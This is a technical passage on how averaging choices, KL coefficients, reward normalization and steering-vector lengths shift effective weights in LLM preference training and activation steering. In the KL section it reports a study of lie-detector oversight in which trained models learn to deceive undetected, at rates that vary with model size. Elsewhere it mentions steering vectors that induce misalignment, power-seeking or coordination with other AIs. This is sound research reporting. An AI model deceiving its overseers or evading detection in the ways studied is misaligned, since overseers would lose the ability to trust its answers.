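total loss = DPO loss + α × (−log π(chosen | x)) / length of the chosen answer.

Lambert gives this version. The DPO term sums over tokens while the supervised term averages over them, so the relative weight set by a given α depends on the answer's length. Both terms raise the probability of each token in the chosen answer, with strength β × sigmoid(−margin) for the DPO term and α / length for the supervised term. The table shows the ratio of the supervised strength to the DPO strength for α = 1 and β = 0.1.

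| Length of the chosen answer | At a margin of 0 | At a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| 100 tokens | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| 400 tokens | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At the start of training, the supervised term is as strong as the DPO term on a 20-token refusal but only a twentieth as strong on a 400-token answer. With a single coefficient, it therefore protects refusals much more than long explanations. If both terms used sums, or both used averages, the ratio would not depend directly on length. With sums, though, α = 1 would make the supervised term 20 times as strong as the DPO term at the start of training, so a developer who changes the averaging also has to choose a new α.

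The second column of ratios is higher because the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays fixed. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes this argument and concludes that an α large enough to fully correct DPO's faults also makes the supervised term dominate the update.

Changing β also shifts the balance. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that β affects the size of the loss as well as the strength of the preference, and proposes dividing the DPO loss by β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 would make every ratio in the table at a margin of 0 ten times larger. Adam doesn't correct this, because the change affects only one term of the sum.

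Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks about financial filings, using averages in both terms, β = 0.5 and a supervised weight of 0.5. By the formula above, the supervised push on each chosen token is twice as strong as the DPO push at a margin of 0, whatever the answer's length. It is 4 times as strong at a margin of 1, 21 times at 3, and about 1,100 times at 7, which the runs reached by the end of training.

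The model got worse at other tasks even with consistent units. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting fields from a filing, by 3.5 points on writing tool calls and by 30 points on assigning queries to one of five labels. Most of the loss on the labeling task occurred while the margin was between 1 and 3. More than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely, while the likelihood of the chosen answers stayed about the same.

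The supervised term may have kept the chosen answers likely, but it may also have contributed to the damage. In about two thirds of the pairs, the chosen answer was an analysis of around 200 words, and no pairs came from the labeling task, whose correct answers are a few tokens long. The supervised term therefore trained the model mostly on long prose. Yuan did not run the method without this term, so the experiment can't separate its effect from DPO's.

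### When a batch is split

A batch is often too large for one processor's memory. Gradient accumulation runs the batch in parts and adds up the gradients before updating the model's parameters. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* illustrates this with eight examples at a time over four steps, which imitates a batch of 32. Training on several processors divides the batch similarly.

The imitation fails if the code averages each part over its own tokens and then averages the results. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* illustrates this with a batch of 16 tokens, split into parts of 10 and 6:

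| | Each token in the first part | Each token in the second part | Whole first part | Whole second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average over the batch | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Average of two averages | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/12 = 0.083 | 50% | 50% |

After the split, each token in the smaller part counts 1.67 times as much as one in the larger part. If the average loss is 1 in the larger part and 2 in the smaller, the reported loss rises from 1.375 to 1.5. The remedy is to count the tokens in the whole batch first, divide each part's summed loss by that count, and add the results.

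If each part holds only one answer, the faulty method turns token-mean into sequence-mean. In the opening example, the refusal gets 5% of the weight when both answers fit in memory together and 50% when they are processed separately, so a setting that developers change to save memory can multiply the refusal's weight by ten. Splitting doesn't change sequence-mean as long as every part has the same number of answers. The right number to divide by therefore depends on the loss. The training service Fireworks AI recommends dividing by the number of tokens for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, but by the number of sequences for DPO.

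This error was present in widely used libraries for years. According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post from a company that makes fine-tuning software, a researcher named Zhaofeng first found it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth trained with the same total batch of 16 split in different ways, and more splitting always gave a higher loss. When Unsloth removed the division from the loss, the curves for all the splits matched, which pointed to the denominator rather than the rounding errors some people had blamed. Unsloth then worked with Hugging Face on a fix for Hugging Face's training code.

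Unsloth also presents a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss when lengths differ. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, which makes short texts harder per token. If long texts are harder per token, the faulty method gives a lower loss. In the 16-token example, average losses of 2 in the first part and 1 in the second give 1.625 with the correct method and 1.5 with the faulty one. A higher loss would therefore be an unreliable test for the error.

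The post compares losses and trained parameters, not the models' behavior. *Tulu 3* provides some evidence that behavior can change too. It reports that models trained with its own code performed differently from those trained in other setups, and it attributes the gap largely to this error. The team switched to summing the loss, which removes the denominator, and adjusted the learning rate. The paper does not report a test of how the error affects safety.

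Reinforcement learning libraries later needed similar corrections. In January 2026, justinvyu (2026) proposed a fix for SkyRL, an open-source library that computed its token-mean as a mean of means. It averaged the loss within each part of a batch, then averaged those means over the parts on each processor, and then over the processors. In the example given with the fix, one part has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 0.3. The old code gives 0.4, but the true token-mean is 0.32.

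Splitting a batch across GPUs can also change the balance between the terms of a loss. Suppose eight GPUs each handle 1,000 tokens, and the software averages their gradients. If the code divides each GPU's summed loss by the global count of 8,000, the averaging divides it by eight again, so the code must multiply by eight to compensate. If it does this for the reward term but not for the KL penalty, the penalty acts at an eighth of its stated coefficient. On a single GPU, the same configuration would apply the full penalty.

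The verl library had to correct how it scales the KL term and the entropy term (a bonus for varied output) on several GPUs. Its pull request 4510, a code change from December 2025, altered this scaling, but the new denominator was wrong. verl documents an aggregation function that is meant to give the same loss however the work is divided. The function takes the global token count and the number of parallel groups as optional inputs, so the balance between terms is preserved only if the code supplies them consistently for every term.

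## The KL coefficient and the scale of the reward

Even when code applies the KL penalty consistently, the penalty's strength depends on the scale of the reward. The coefficient β weighs the KL divergence, which has no units, against a reward in whatever units the reward model or rule uses. β is therefore in the same units as the reward, and a value such as 0.04 can be strict for one reward and negligible for another.

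### The policy that training aims for

For one prompt, training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

summed over all possible answers y. Consider the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

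The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form.

The reward appears in π* only as r/β. Multiplying every reward by c gives e^(cr/β), the same as dividing β by c. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore produce different policies even if they rank every pair of answers identically.

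For any two answers, π* multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). So β is the reward gap that multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the gap is the log-odds that a labeler prefers A, so if 75% of labelers prefer A, the fitted gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. With β = 1, π* then triples the odds of A. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If extra training had doubled the reward model's scores, β = 1 would multiply the odds by nine. Readers of a paper that reports β = 0.1 but not the spread of its rewards can't tell how strongly the penalty restrained the model.

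### A simulation with the wrong scale

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) simulates the effect on a model small enough for exact calculation. Enrichment means giving a model hints during training so that more of its rollouts succeed. If the hints make every rewarded answer four times as common and the algorithm doesn't correct for this, the reward counts four times as much relative to the KL penalty.

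In Kim and Barke's experiment, the model wrote four tokens from a vocabulary of three, so it had 81 possible answers, all equally likely at the start. Three answers received a reward of 1, nine received 0.5 and the rest received 0. The KL coefficient was 0.4. Kim and Barke multiplied the reward's gradient by factors from 1/16 to 64 and left the KL penalty's gradient unchanged. They divided the learning rate by the same factor, so that only the balance between the two terms changed.

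With factors above 1, the original objective (reward minus 0.4 times the KL divergence) peaked around step 70 and then fell. With factors below 1, the objective did not fall, but the reward leveled off much lower. The table, calculated from the formula for π*, shows where such runs would end if they converged.

| Reward multiplied by | Equivalent β | Average reward | KL from the start | Original objective |
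|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6.4 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1/4 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 3.17 | −0.28 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 3.30 | −0.32 |

The untrained model scores 0.09 on the original objective, so by the developer's stated priorities, a fourfold error in scale is worse than no training. Someone who tracked the rescaled objective would instead see steady improvement. Kim and Barke add that the runs with a loosened penalty earned more raw reward, and that some developers would accept the drift in exchange.

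### Adding or removing a reward

Adding a second reward multiplies π* by another factor, e^(r₂/β), before the probabilities are rescaled. The pull of the first reward stays the same, but the total drift usually grows. When β is large compared with the spread of the total reward R, the KL divergence between π* and the reference model is approximately

Var(R) / (2β²).

Adding a second reward with the same spread as the first doubles the variance of the total if the two are uncorrelated, which doubles the drift. The developer must raise β by 41% to undo this. If the two rewards are perfectly correlated, the drift quadruples and β must double.

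The overall size of the weights also matters. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 set the same balance between two rewards as weights of 1 and 1, but they halve the standard deviation of the total reward, which acts like doubling β. Switching between these conventions therefore changes how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy.

Removing a component from a reward has a similar effect. Lamparth and colleagues study corrections that subtract a known bias from a reward model, such as a bias toward long answers. Suppose length accounts for 36% of the reward's variance and is unrelated to the rest. Subtracting it reduces the reward's standard deviation to 0.8 of its old value, which is like raising β by 25%. If length is correlated with other features, the subtraction can even increase the standard deviation. Comparing models trained on the original and corrected rewards at the same β therefore mixes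 the effect of removing the bias with the effect of changing the relative strength of the KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues suggest rescaling the corrected reward to its original scale, which separates the two effects.

### What normalization does to β

GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation σ. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the division doesn't reach it, and each step follows

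∇E[r] / σ − β∇KL = (1/σ) × (∇E[r] − βσ∇KL).

In raw reward units, the coefficient is therefore βσ. Lamparth and colleagues derive the same result for normalization over a whole batch.

This calculation treats σ as a constant, as the algorithm does when it computes the gradient. A change in the policy also changes σ, but the algorithm accounts for this only when it recomputes σ at the next step. So βσ describes the balance at one step, and its value changes during the run.

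Normalization removes the dependence on the reward's units, because multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies σ by ten and leaves the advantages unchanged. But σ differs from prompt to prompt, so the KL coefficient in raw reward units does too. The table gives this coefficient for right-or-wrong rewards and β = 0.04.

| Pass rate | σ | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
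| 50% | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

In very large groups, the penalty is five times weaker relative to the reward on a prompt that the model nearly always solves than on one it solves half the time. In groups of eight, the difference shrinks to a factor of 1.4. At a 99% pass rate, about 92% of these groups contain only right answers, so only the penalty acts on them. In the remaining groups, dividing by σ strengthens the reward. The last column averages over both kinds of group, using a formula from Kim and Barke. In their example with groups of 16, GRPO multiplies the reward gradient by 3.16 on average at a 5% pass rate and by 1.87 at 50%. Dividing β = 0.04 by these factors gives coefficients of 0.013 and 0.021.

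In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) analyze how far the optimal policy drifts from the starting policy. With raw right-or-wrong rewards, the leading term of this drift is p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the prompt's pass rate and β is the KL coefficient. With normalized rewards, it is 1/(2β²) at any pass rate. Based on this term, the policy would drift about a twenty-fifth as far on a prompt with a 99% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate under raw rewards, and equally far on both under normalized rewards.

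But the approximation fails at the coefficients people use. With β = 0.04 and a 50% pass rate, 1/(2β²) is 312, while the exact divergence is 24.3. At such a small β, the best policy is right almost every time with or without normalization, since even the raw reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by e²⁵. Differences in βσ therefore have less effect on the policy that training would eventually reach than on how strongly the penalty opposes side effects during training, such as a change of style that the reward neither favors nor punishes. The GRPO runs of Liu and colleagues use a KL coefficient of 0, so they don't test either formula.

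When the total reward is normalized, adding a second reward can also strengthen the KL penalty relative to the first. Suppose a run trains only on a normalized safety score whose raw standard deviation is 0.2, so the KL coefficient is 0.2β in raw safety points. If the developer adds a helpfulness score with a standard deviation of 3 and normalizes the total, the raw standard deviation rises to 3.01 and the coefficient to 3.01β. The penalty is now 15 times stronger relative to a point of safety, although nobody changed β or the weight on safety.

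If the algorithm normalizes each reward first and then adds them with weights of 1, the KL penalty instead becomes weaker relative to the reward, because the sum of K uncorrelated normalized rewards has a standard deviation of √K. GDPO prevents this by standardizing the sums over the batch as its last step.

### Summing or averaging the penalty

The KL divergence between two models' whole answers is a sum over tokens. If the divergence averages 0.001 per token, it totals 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 4 for a 4,000-token answer. At β = 0.04, those answers lose 0.004 and 0.16 of a reward point. A model that reasons at length therefore receives a much larger penalty for the same change per token.

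Averaging over the tokens removes the dependence on length. Both answers in the example would then lose 0.00004 of a point. For the longer one, that is the same as dividing β by 4,000. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses this averaging to train small models to answer in the user's language from English documents.

The comparison also depends on how the code treats the reward. Sequence-mean averaging divides the reward's part of the loss by the answer's length as well, so the two divisions cancel. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and β = 0.04, the possible combinations are:

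| Reward term | KL penalty | Equivalent β with both summed |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | 0.04 |
| Averaged | Averaged | 0.04 |
| Summed | Averaged | 0.00004 |
| Averaged | Summed | 40 |

In Hugging Face's formulas for GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, each token's loss includes both the advantage and the KL penalty, so both are averaged the same way. The choice of formula still determines which answers' drift counts most. For example, sequence-mean averaging penalizes a given amount of drift on a token less in a long answer than in a short one.

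### In the reward or in the loss

Many RLHF systems subtract the KL penalty from the reward before they compute the advantage. Any later normalization then divides both by the same number, so the coefficient remains β in raw reward units, and multiplying the original reward by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to it. If the penalty is in the loss and the reward is normalized, multiplying the reward by ten has no effect, but the penalty's strength relative to the raw reward depends on σ, the standard deviation used to normalize it. Two teams can therefore report the same reward and the same β but restrain their models differently.

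A drawback of putting the KL penalty in the reward is that normalizing within groups cancels its coefficient, β, when every answer to a prompt is correct. Suppose four correct answers each earn a reward of 1. Two are more likely than under the reference model, with log-probability ratios of 2, and the other two have ratios of 0. With β = 0.04, the totals are 0.92, 0.92, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. With β = 0.004, the advantages are the same. The coefficient of a small length penalty cancels in the same way. A KL penalty in the loss keeps its stated size on such prompts, provided the code scales it correctly across processors, which verl at one point did not.

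Normalizing the reward can also break the equivalence between two common ways of writing the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *Distill Where the Student Goes* first weights the reward by 1 − α and the KL divergence by α, then divides by 1 − α to get a KL coefficient of β = α/(1 − α). An α of 0.9 therefore gives a β of 9. If code multiplied the reward by 0.1 and then normalized it, the 0.1 would cancel, leaving a KL coefficient of 0.9 instead of the intended 9. The paper avoids this by training on the converted form.

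### How the estimator changes the gradient

Computing the KL divergence exactly requires the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, so code often estimates it from the sampled token alone. Let x be log(π / π_ref) for that token. Three estimates are common, and they behave differently when the code places them in the loss and differentiates them:

- x has the gradient ∇ log π, which averages to zero. The penalty then does nothing except add noise.
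- x²/2 has the gradient x · ∇ log π, which averages to the exact gradient of the KL divergence for that token.
- e^(−x) + x − 1 has the gradient (1 − e^(−x)) · ∇ log π, which averages to the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

TRL uses the last of these. It and x both equal the KL divergence on average, so a log of their values would not reveal the difference in gradients. Close to the reference model, the gradients of x²/2 and TRL's estimate nearly agree. Further away, they diverge:

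| Probability compared with the reference model | Factor on ∇ log π, x²/2 | Factor on ∇ log π, TRL's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| One tenth | −2.3 | −9 |
| One hundredth | −4.6 | −99 |

The factor in TRL's estimate never exceeds 1, however much more likely a token becomes. It barely restrains a habit that training has already made very common, but it has a strong effect when a token that the reference model would use has almost disappeared. When the penalty is part of the reward, x is a sound choice because the code multiplies it by ∇ log π and doesn't differentiate it.

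Some code estimates the KL divergence by keeping the most likely tokens separate and merging the rest into one group. Zhang proves that this underestimates the divergence by exactly the drift within the merged group, so a change confined to those rare tokens adds nothing to the KL penalty.

Papers also differ in which model they measure drift from. Zhang uses the policy that generated the rollouts, which may be only a few steps old, and so needs no separate reference model. If ten rounds each reached their optimum, and each optimum became the reference for the next round, the final policy would be proportional to π_ref × e^(10r/β), where π_ref is the policy before the first round. A β of 1 per round would then allow as much drift as a β of 0.1 against a fixed reference. *Distill Where the Student Goes* measures divergence from a larger teacher model, so a higher β makes the student more like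 the teacher and may move it further from its own starting point.

### Holding drift at a target

Instead of choosing β, a developer can choose the amount of drift and let the software adjust β. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) had to do this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* to compare models of different sizes. In their method, a lie detector reads a model's internal activations and flags suspicious answers for a more careful labeler. They tested whether larger models trained this way deceive less, using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 600 million to 32 billion.

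An earlier study of the method used a fixed KL coefficient, β. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a fixed coefficient gives different drift at different model sizes, and deception depends partly on drift. A trend in deception across sizes at one β would therefore combine the effect of size with the effect of how tightly the KL penalty restrains each model. The reward's scale may contribute to the difference in drift, since each size had a separately trained reward model. The speed of learning may also contribute, since all the models used the same learning rates.

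A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering, adjusts the KL coefficient to keep the divergence near a target of 0.15. The coefficient is the sum of 5 times the current excess over the target, 0.01 times the accumulated excess, and 50 times a smoothed measure of how fast the divergence is rising. If the divergence is 0.17 and rising by 0.001 per step, with an accumulated excess of 2, the coefficient is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.17. It never falls below 0.05, so some penalty remains even when the divergence is below the target.

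The measured KL divergence stayed close to 0.15 across model sizes. With a detector that catches 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Because the models drifted about equally, differences in how strongly the KL penalty restrained them are unlikely to explain the trend.

A controller makes the scale of the total reward almost irrelevant. If the rewards grow tenfold, the controller raises β until drift returns to the target. However, it doesn't correct the balance between rewards, which share a fixed amount of drift. By the approximation above, adding a second, uncorrelated reward with the same spread raises β by 41% and cuts the gain in the first reward by about 29%. The target's units also matter, since a target of 0.15 per answer is much stricter than 0.15 per token.

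A larger KL coefficient isn't automatically safer, because it gives more weight to an objective that preserves the reference model's faults along with its good behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two influences on the final deception rate: how deceptive the reference model already was, and how strongly the reward model favored undetected lies. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, they found no statistically significant difference between the sizes of the two effects.

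### Training without a penalty

Many recent recipes set β to zero. Zero is the default in TRL, and Hugging Face cites several studies, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, that found the KL term unnecessary for GRPO. DAPO and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also leave it out. These studies mainly use reasoning problems with checkable answers, which give a model less room to exploit the reward than a learned reward model does. Coste and colleagues used learned reward models and needed a KL penalty.

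Setting β = 0 removes the KL penalty, but other parts of training still limit drift. Policy-gradient training can reinforce only answers that the model already gives, and right-or-wrong rewards stop contributing to the gradient once all the answers in a group are correct. The learning rate and the number of steps also limit how far the parameters move.

Clipping limits how much the loss can reward a change in a token's probability during one batch. It measures each change from the policy that generated the batch, so changes can accumulate across batches. Clipping therefore doesn't replace the KL penalty, although it is often treated as a substitute. The GRPO runs in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* used an upper limit of 28%, and ten batches in a row at that limit would make a token almost 12 times as likely. TRL makes one update per batch by default, and Hugging Face notes that the clipped objective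 then reduces to the unclipped one.

Setting β to zero removes the tradeoff between reward and drift from the objective. With a single reward, multiplying all the scores by ten then no longer changes the best policy, and Adam largely cancels the effect on the size of the steps. Reward scales still affect the balance between several rewards, and between the rewards and any other term in the loss, such as a bonus for varied output. The length of training also partly replaces the penalty as a limit on drift. A developer who doubles the number of steps usually allows more drift without changing any coefficient in the configuration.

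With β = 0, the many policies that answer every question correctly all score equally. Even a very small positive β favors the one that keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers, which helps preserve behavior that no reward measures.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* offers some evidence that dropping the KL term can hurt performance. Models trained on rewards alone sometimes answered in the right language less often than before training, even though one of the rewards was for using the right language. Adding the KL term prevented losses of up to about 27 percentage points. But this KL term pulls the model toward a stronger teacher, so part of the benefit may come from what the model learns from the teacher.

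Developers who drop the penalty can still monitor drift, but by default TRL records the KL divergence from the reference model only when β is nonzero.

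## The length of steering vectors, alone and in combination

Activation steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without training, so it involves no rewards, losses or KL penalty. But a developer who steers toward several traits at once still chooses a coefficient for each, and each coefficient multiplies a vector that has its own scale, which is its length.

### From contrasting examples to a push

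A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, the *activation*. Many traits of the text, such as its tone or the writer's honesty, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. To find such a direction, a developer collects pairs of examples that differ in one trait. In a pair from Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a question offers $10 now or $100 after a week. One copy ends with the impatient answer and the other with the patient one. The *steering vector* for impatience is the mean difference over many such pairs:

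v = average of (activation with the trait − activation without it).

While the model writes, the code adds the vector to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the *steering coefficient*. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs for each vector, because the single pair of an earlier method left more noise in it. The paper's name for the procedure, usually shortened to CAA, has stuck.

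The activation moves a distance of α‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A coefficient of 2 on a vector of length 3 and a coefficient of 0.5 on a vector of length 12 both move it by 6. Readers can therefore tell little about the size of the push from a published α unless the paper also reports ‖v‖.

### Where the length comes from

The length depends first on how well the pairs agree. Two differences of length 1 that point the same way have a mean of length 1. If they are perpendicular the mean has length 0.71, and if they are opposite it is zero. For n differences of equal length ℓ,

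‖v‖² = ℓ² × [c + (1 − c)/n],

where c is the average cosine between two of them. (The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

Braun measured this for 36 behaviors in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The individual differences were about twice as long as their mean for the behaviors that responded best to steering, and more than four times as long for those that responded worst. The formula gives an average cosine of about 0.25 for the first group and at most 0.06 for the second. A short vector is often a sign that no single direction fits the behavior well. A larger α makes up for the short length but does not improve the direction. Depending on the behavior, steering moved the model the wrong way on 3% to 50% of test questions.

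The number of pairs also affects the length. With an average cosine of 0.06, ten pairs give a vector of length 0.39ℓ and 250 pairs give one of 0.25ℓ, and the extra length with ten pairs is noise. This may help explain a result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters toward 50 behaviors. Vectors made from more examples tolerated larger coefficients before the text broke down, which Bas and Novak attribute to better vectors. But they also report that the raw differences shrank as the number of examples grew. A shorter vector needs a larger coefficient to shift the activations by the same amount, so some of the increase in coefficient only compensates for the shorter vector.

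Vector length also varies by model and layer. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 traits of writing style from two models of similar size. They derived coefficients from the average vector length, and these imply an average of about 15 at layer 16 and 29 at layer 20 in a Qwen model, but only 2 and 4 at the same layers in a Llama model. A coefficient of 1 therefore moves Qwen's activations about seven times as far as Llama's, although Qwen's activations may also be longer.

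Raw length is a poor guide to steering success. Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between a behavior's "separation" and how strongly the steered model showed it. Their paper describes separation both as the difference between activations and as the difference between trait scores, so it is unclear which one the correlation used. Length may predict success poorly in part because it mixes the size of the individual differences with their agreement, and Braun found that agreement predicts steerability.

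### What happens as the coefficient rises

A steering vector has little effect if it is too short and degrades the text if it is too long. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient rose, most traits grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate value and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily toward zero. Personas such as a pirate reached a high peak at modest coefficients, personality traits and misaligned behaviors had lower peaks and declined earlier, and a few formatting habits kept getting stronger.

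Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found the same rise and fall in coherent harmful answers, which became more common as α rose through the lower values tested, then rarer at higher values, where the text became incoherent. They built their vector from the difference between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original. Their main experiments used α = 3.

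*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger coefficients. A small Gemma model kept nearly all its accuracy on general knowledge questions at coefficients below 50, but lost it quickly between 50 and 150. Soo and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, so their coefficient is the length of the added vector. Without the vector lengths from the other study, we can't tell whether a coefficient of 3 there adds a longer vector than a coefficient of 50 here.

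The layer changes the result even at a fixed coefficient. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) steered a Llama model toward humor and sycophancy together. With CAA's coefficient held constant, the average trait score was 0.7 out of 10 at layers 4 and 28, but 6.1 at layer 16. The score at layer 16 is misleading because coherence there fell to 50 out of 100 and most of the output was gibberish.

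### Two vectors, one coefficient

Suppose a developer wants answers to be both honest and warm. The honesty vector has length 2, the warmth vector has length 8, and the two are perpendicular. With α = 1 for both, their sum has length √(4 + 64) ≈ 8.25 and lies 14 degrees from the warmth vector and 76 degrees from the honesty vector. Honesty contributes 4 of the 68 units of squared length, an effective weight of 6%. To push equally on both traits, the developer would need an honesty coefficient four times the warmth coefficient.

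If the vectors are not perpendicular, each also moves the activation along the other's direction. With cosine c, the activation moves by 2 + 8c along the honesty direction and by 8 + 2c along the warmth direction:

| Cosine between the vectors | Movement toward honesty | Movement toward warmth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | −1.6 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| +0.46 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| +0.87 | 9.0 | 9.7 |

In the first row, the developer tries to increase honesty but reduces it. The effect on honesty changes sign at a cosine of −0.25. The sum is never more than 14.5 degrees from the longer vector, whatever the cosine.

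The cosines in the table were measured between real pairs of steering vectors. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Ghasemi and colleagues measured −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and +0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. The cosine of +0.87 is between the vectors for seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, in a study discussed below.

They also compared the lengths of trait vectors at different layers. At layer 7, the longest vector had 2.8 times the length of the shortest. The ratio fell to 1.4 at layer 14 and was 1.6 at layer 21. If those two vectors were perpendicular and a developer added them with equal coefficients, the longer one would supply 89%, 66% and 72% of the sum's squared length at those layers. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth, so moving the same sum to another layer can change which trait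 dominates. These ratios are smaller than the "orders of magnitude" mentioned in the paper's introduction, and far smaller than some gaps between reward scales, but they are large enough to matter. The cosines between vectors can distort the balance between traits as much as the lengths can.

### Giving every vector the same length

The obvious remedy is to rescale the vectors to a common length, much as some algorithms normalize each reward before adding them. One version takes the common length from the set of traits under study. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, attribute this approach to CAA and object that the push on one trait then depends on which others are in the set. Suppose the code rescales every vector to the average length, so that vectors of lengths 2 and 8 both get length 5. If the developer adds a third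 trait with a vector of length 20, the average rises to 10 and the push on the first two traits doubles at the same α, even if the developer never steers toward the third.

Scaling every vector to length 1 avoids the problem, as long as α does not come from the set either. Subbiah and colleagues compared this with three other ways of combining two traits. They had first tuned a layer and a coefficient for each trait alone, choosing the strongest expression that kept coherence at 75 or more. They then combined the vectors as follows:

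- Orthogonalized: remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both at their tuned coefficients.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own layer with its tuned coefficient.
- Tuned mean: average the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned coefficient.
- Unit length: average the two vectors after scaling each to length 1, then multiply by a shared α equal to twice the average vector length at that layer.

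The table gives the average scores for the first and second trait, and for coherence, all out of 100.

| Method | Qwen, traits | Qwen, coherence | Llama, traits | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | 45.2 / 48.3 | 36.8 | 63.9 / 49.0 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 51.3 / 48.5 | 40.5 | 55.2 / 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 43.2 / 47.6 | 47.9 | 61.9 / 42.8 | 65.0 |
| Unit length, layer 16 | 39.4 / 33.5 | 97.0 | 51.0 / 41.4 | 94.5 |
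| Unit length, layer 20 | 63.0 / 49.7 | 75.9 | 55.8 / 42.6 | 87.6 |

Steering toward several traits at once lowered average trait expression by 15.7 to 40.1 points compared with steering toward one at a time. Only the unit-length methods kept the text coherent. Subbiah and colleagues consider unit length the most effective method overall, but report that one trait often dominated and that this seemed more common with unit length than with the other methods. Giving the vectors equal length removes the tuned coefficients, which had partly compensated for differences in how easily the traits respond to steering.

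The averages support that last claim for Qwen but not for Llama. For Qwen, the gap between the two traits is 13.3 points with unit length at layer 20 and at most 4.4 with the tuned methods. For Llama, the tuned mean has the largest gap, at 19.1 points. The averages can also hide gaps within pairs, because a gap favoring the first trait in one pair offsets a gap favoring the second in another.

The methods also differ in total strength, which makes them hard to compare. Orthogonalizing keeps the first push at full strength and shortens the second when the two overlap. At a cosine of 0.87, the second vector keeps only 49% of its length. With unit-length scaling, each trait gets half of α, which is the push that a coefficient of 1 gives a vector of average length. The single-trait search started at a coefficient of 1 and went up to about 5, so unit-length scaling probably pushed many traits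 less than their tuned coefficients did. That alone would produce weaker traits and more coherent text, as seen in the runs at layer 16. A fair test would raise α until every method reached the same coherence and then compare the traits.

When the code averages n perpendicular unit vectors, each trait gets a push of α/n, and the total push has length α/√n. Going from two traits to four halves the push on each and cuts the total by 29%. This explains why Subbiah and colleagues found that coherence rose as they added traits, while expression fell until most methods showed little or none at four. They conclude that α probably has to grow with the number of traits. Adding the unit vectors instead of averaging them would keep each push constant, but the total would grow with √n.

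### Why equal lengths do not have equal effects

For small pushes, the change in behavior is roughly

change in the trait = α × ‖v‖ × s,

where s is the model's sensitivity, meaning how much the trait changes when the activation moves one unit along v. Scaling to unit length makes ‖v‖ equal for all traits but does nothing about s.

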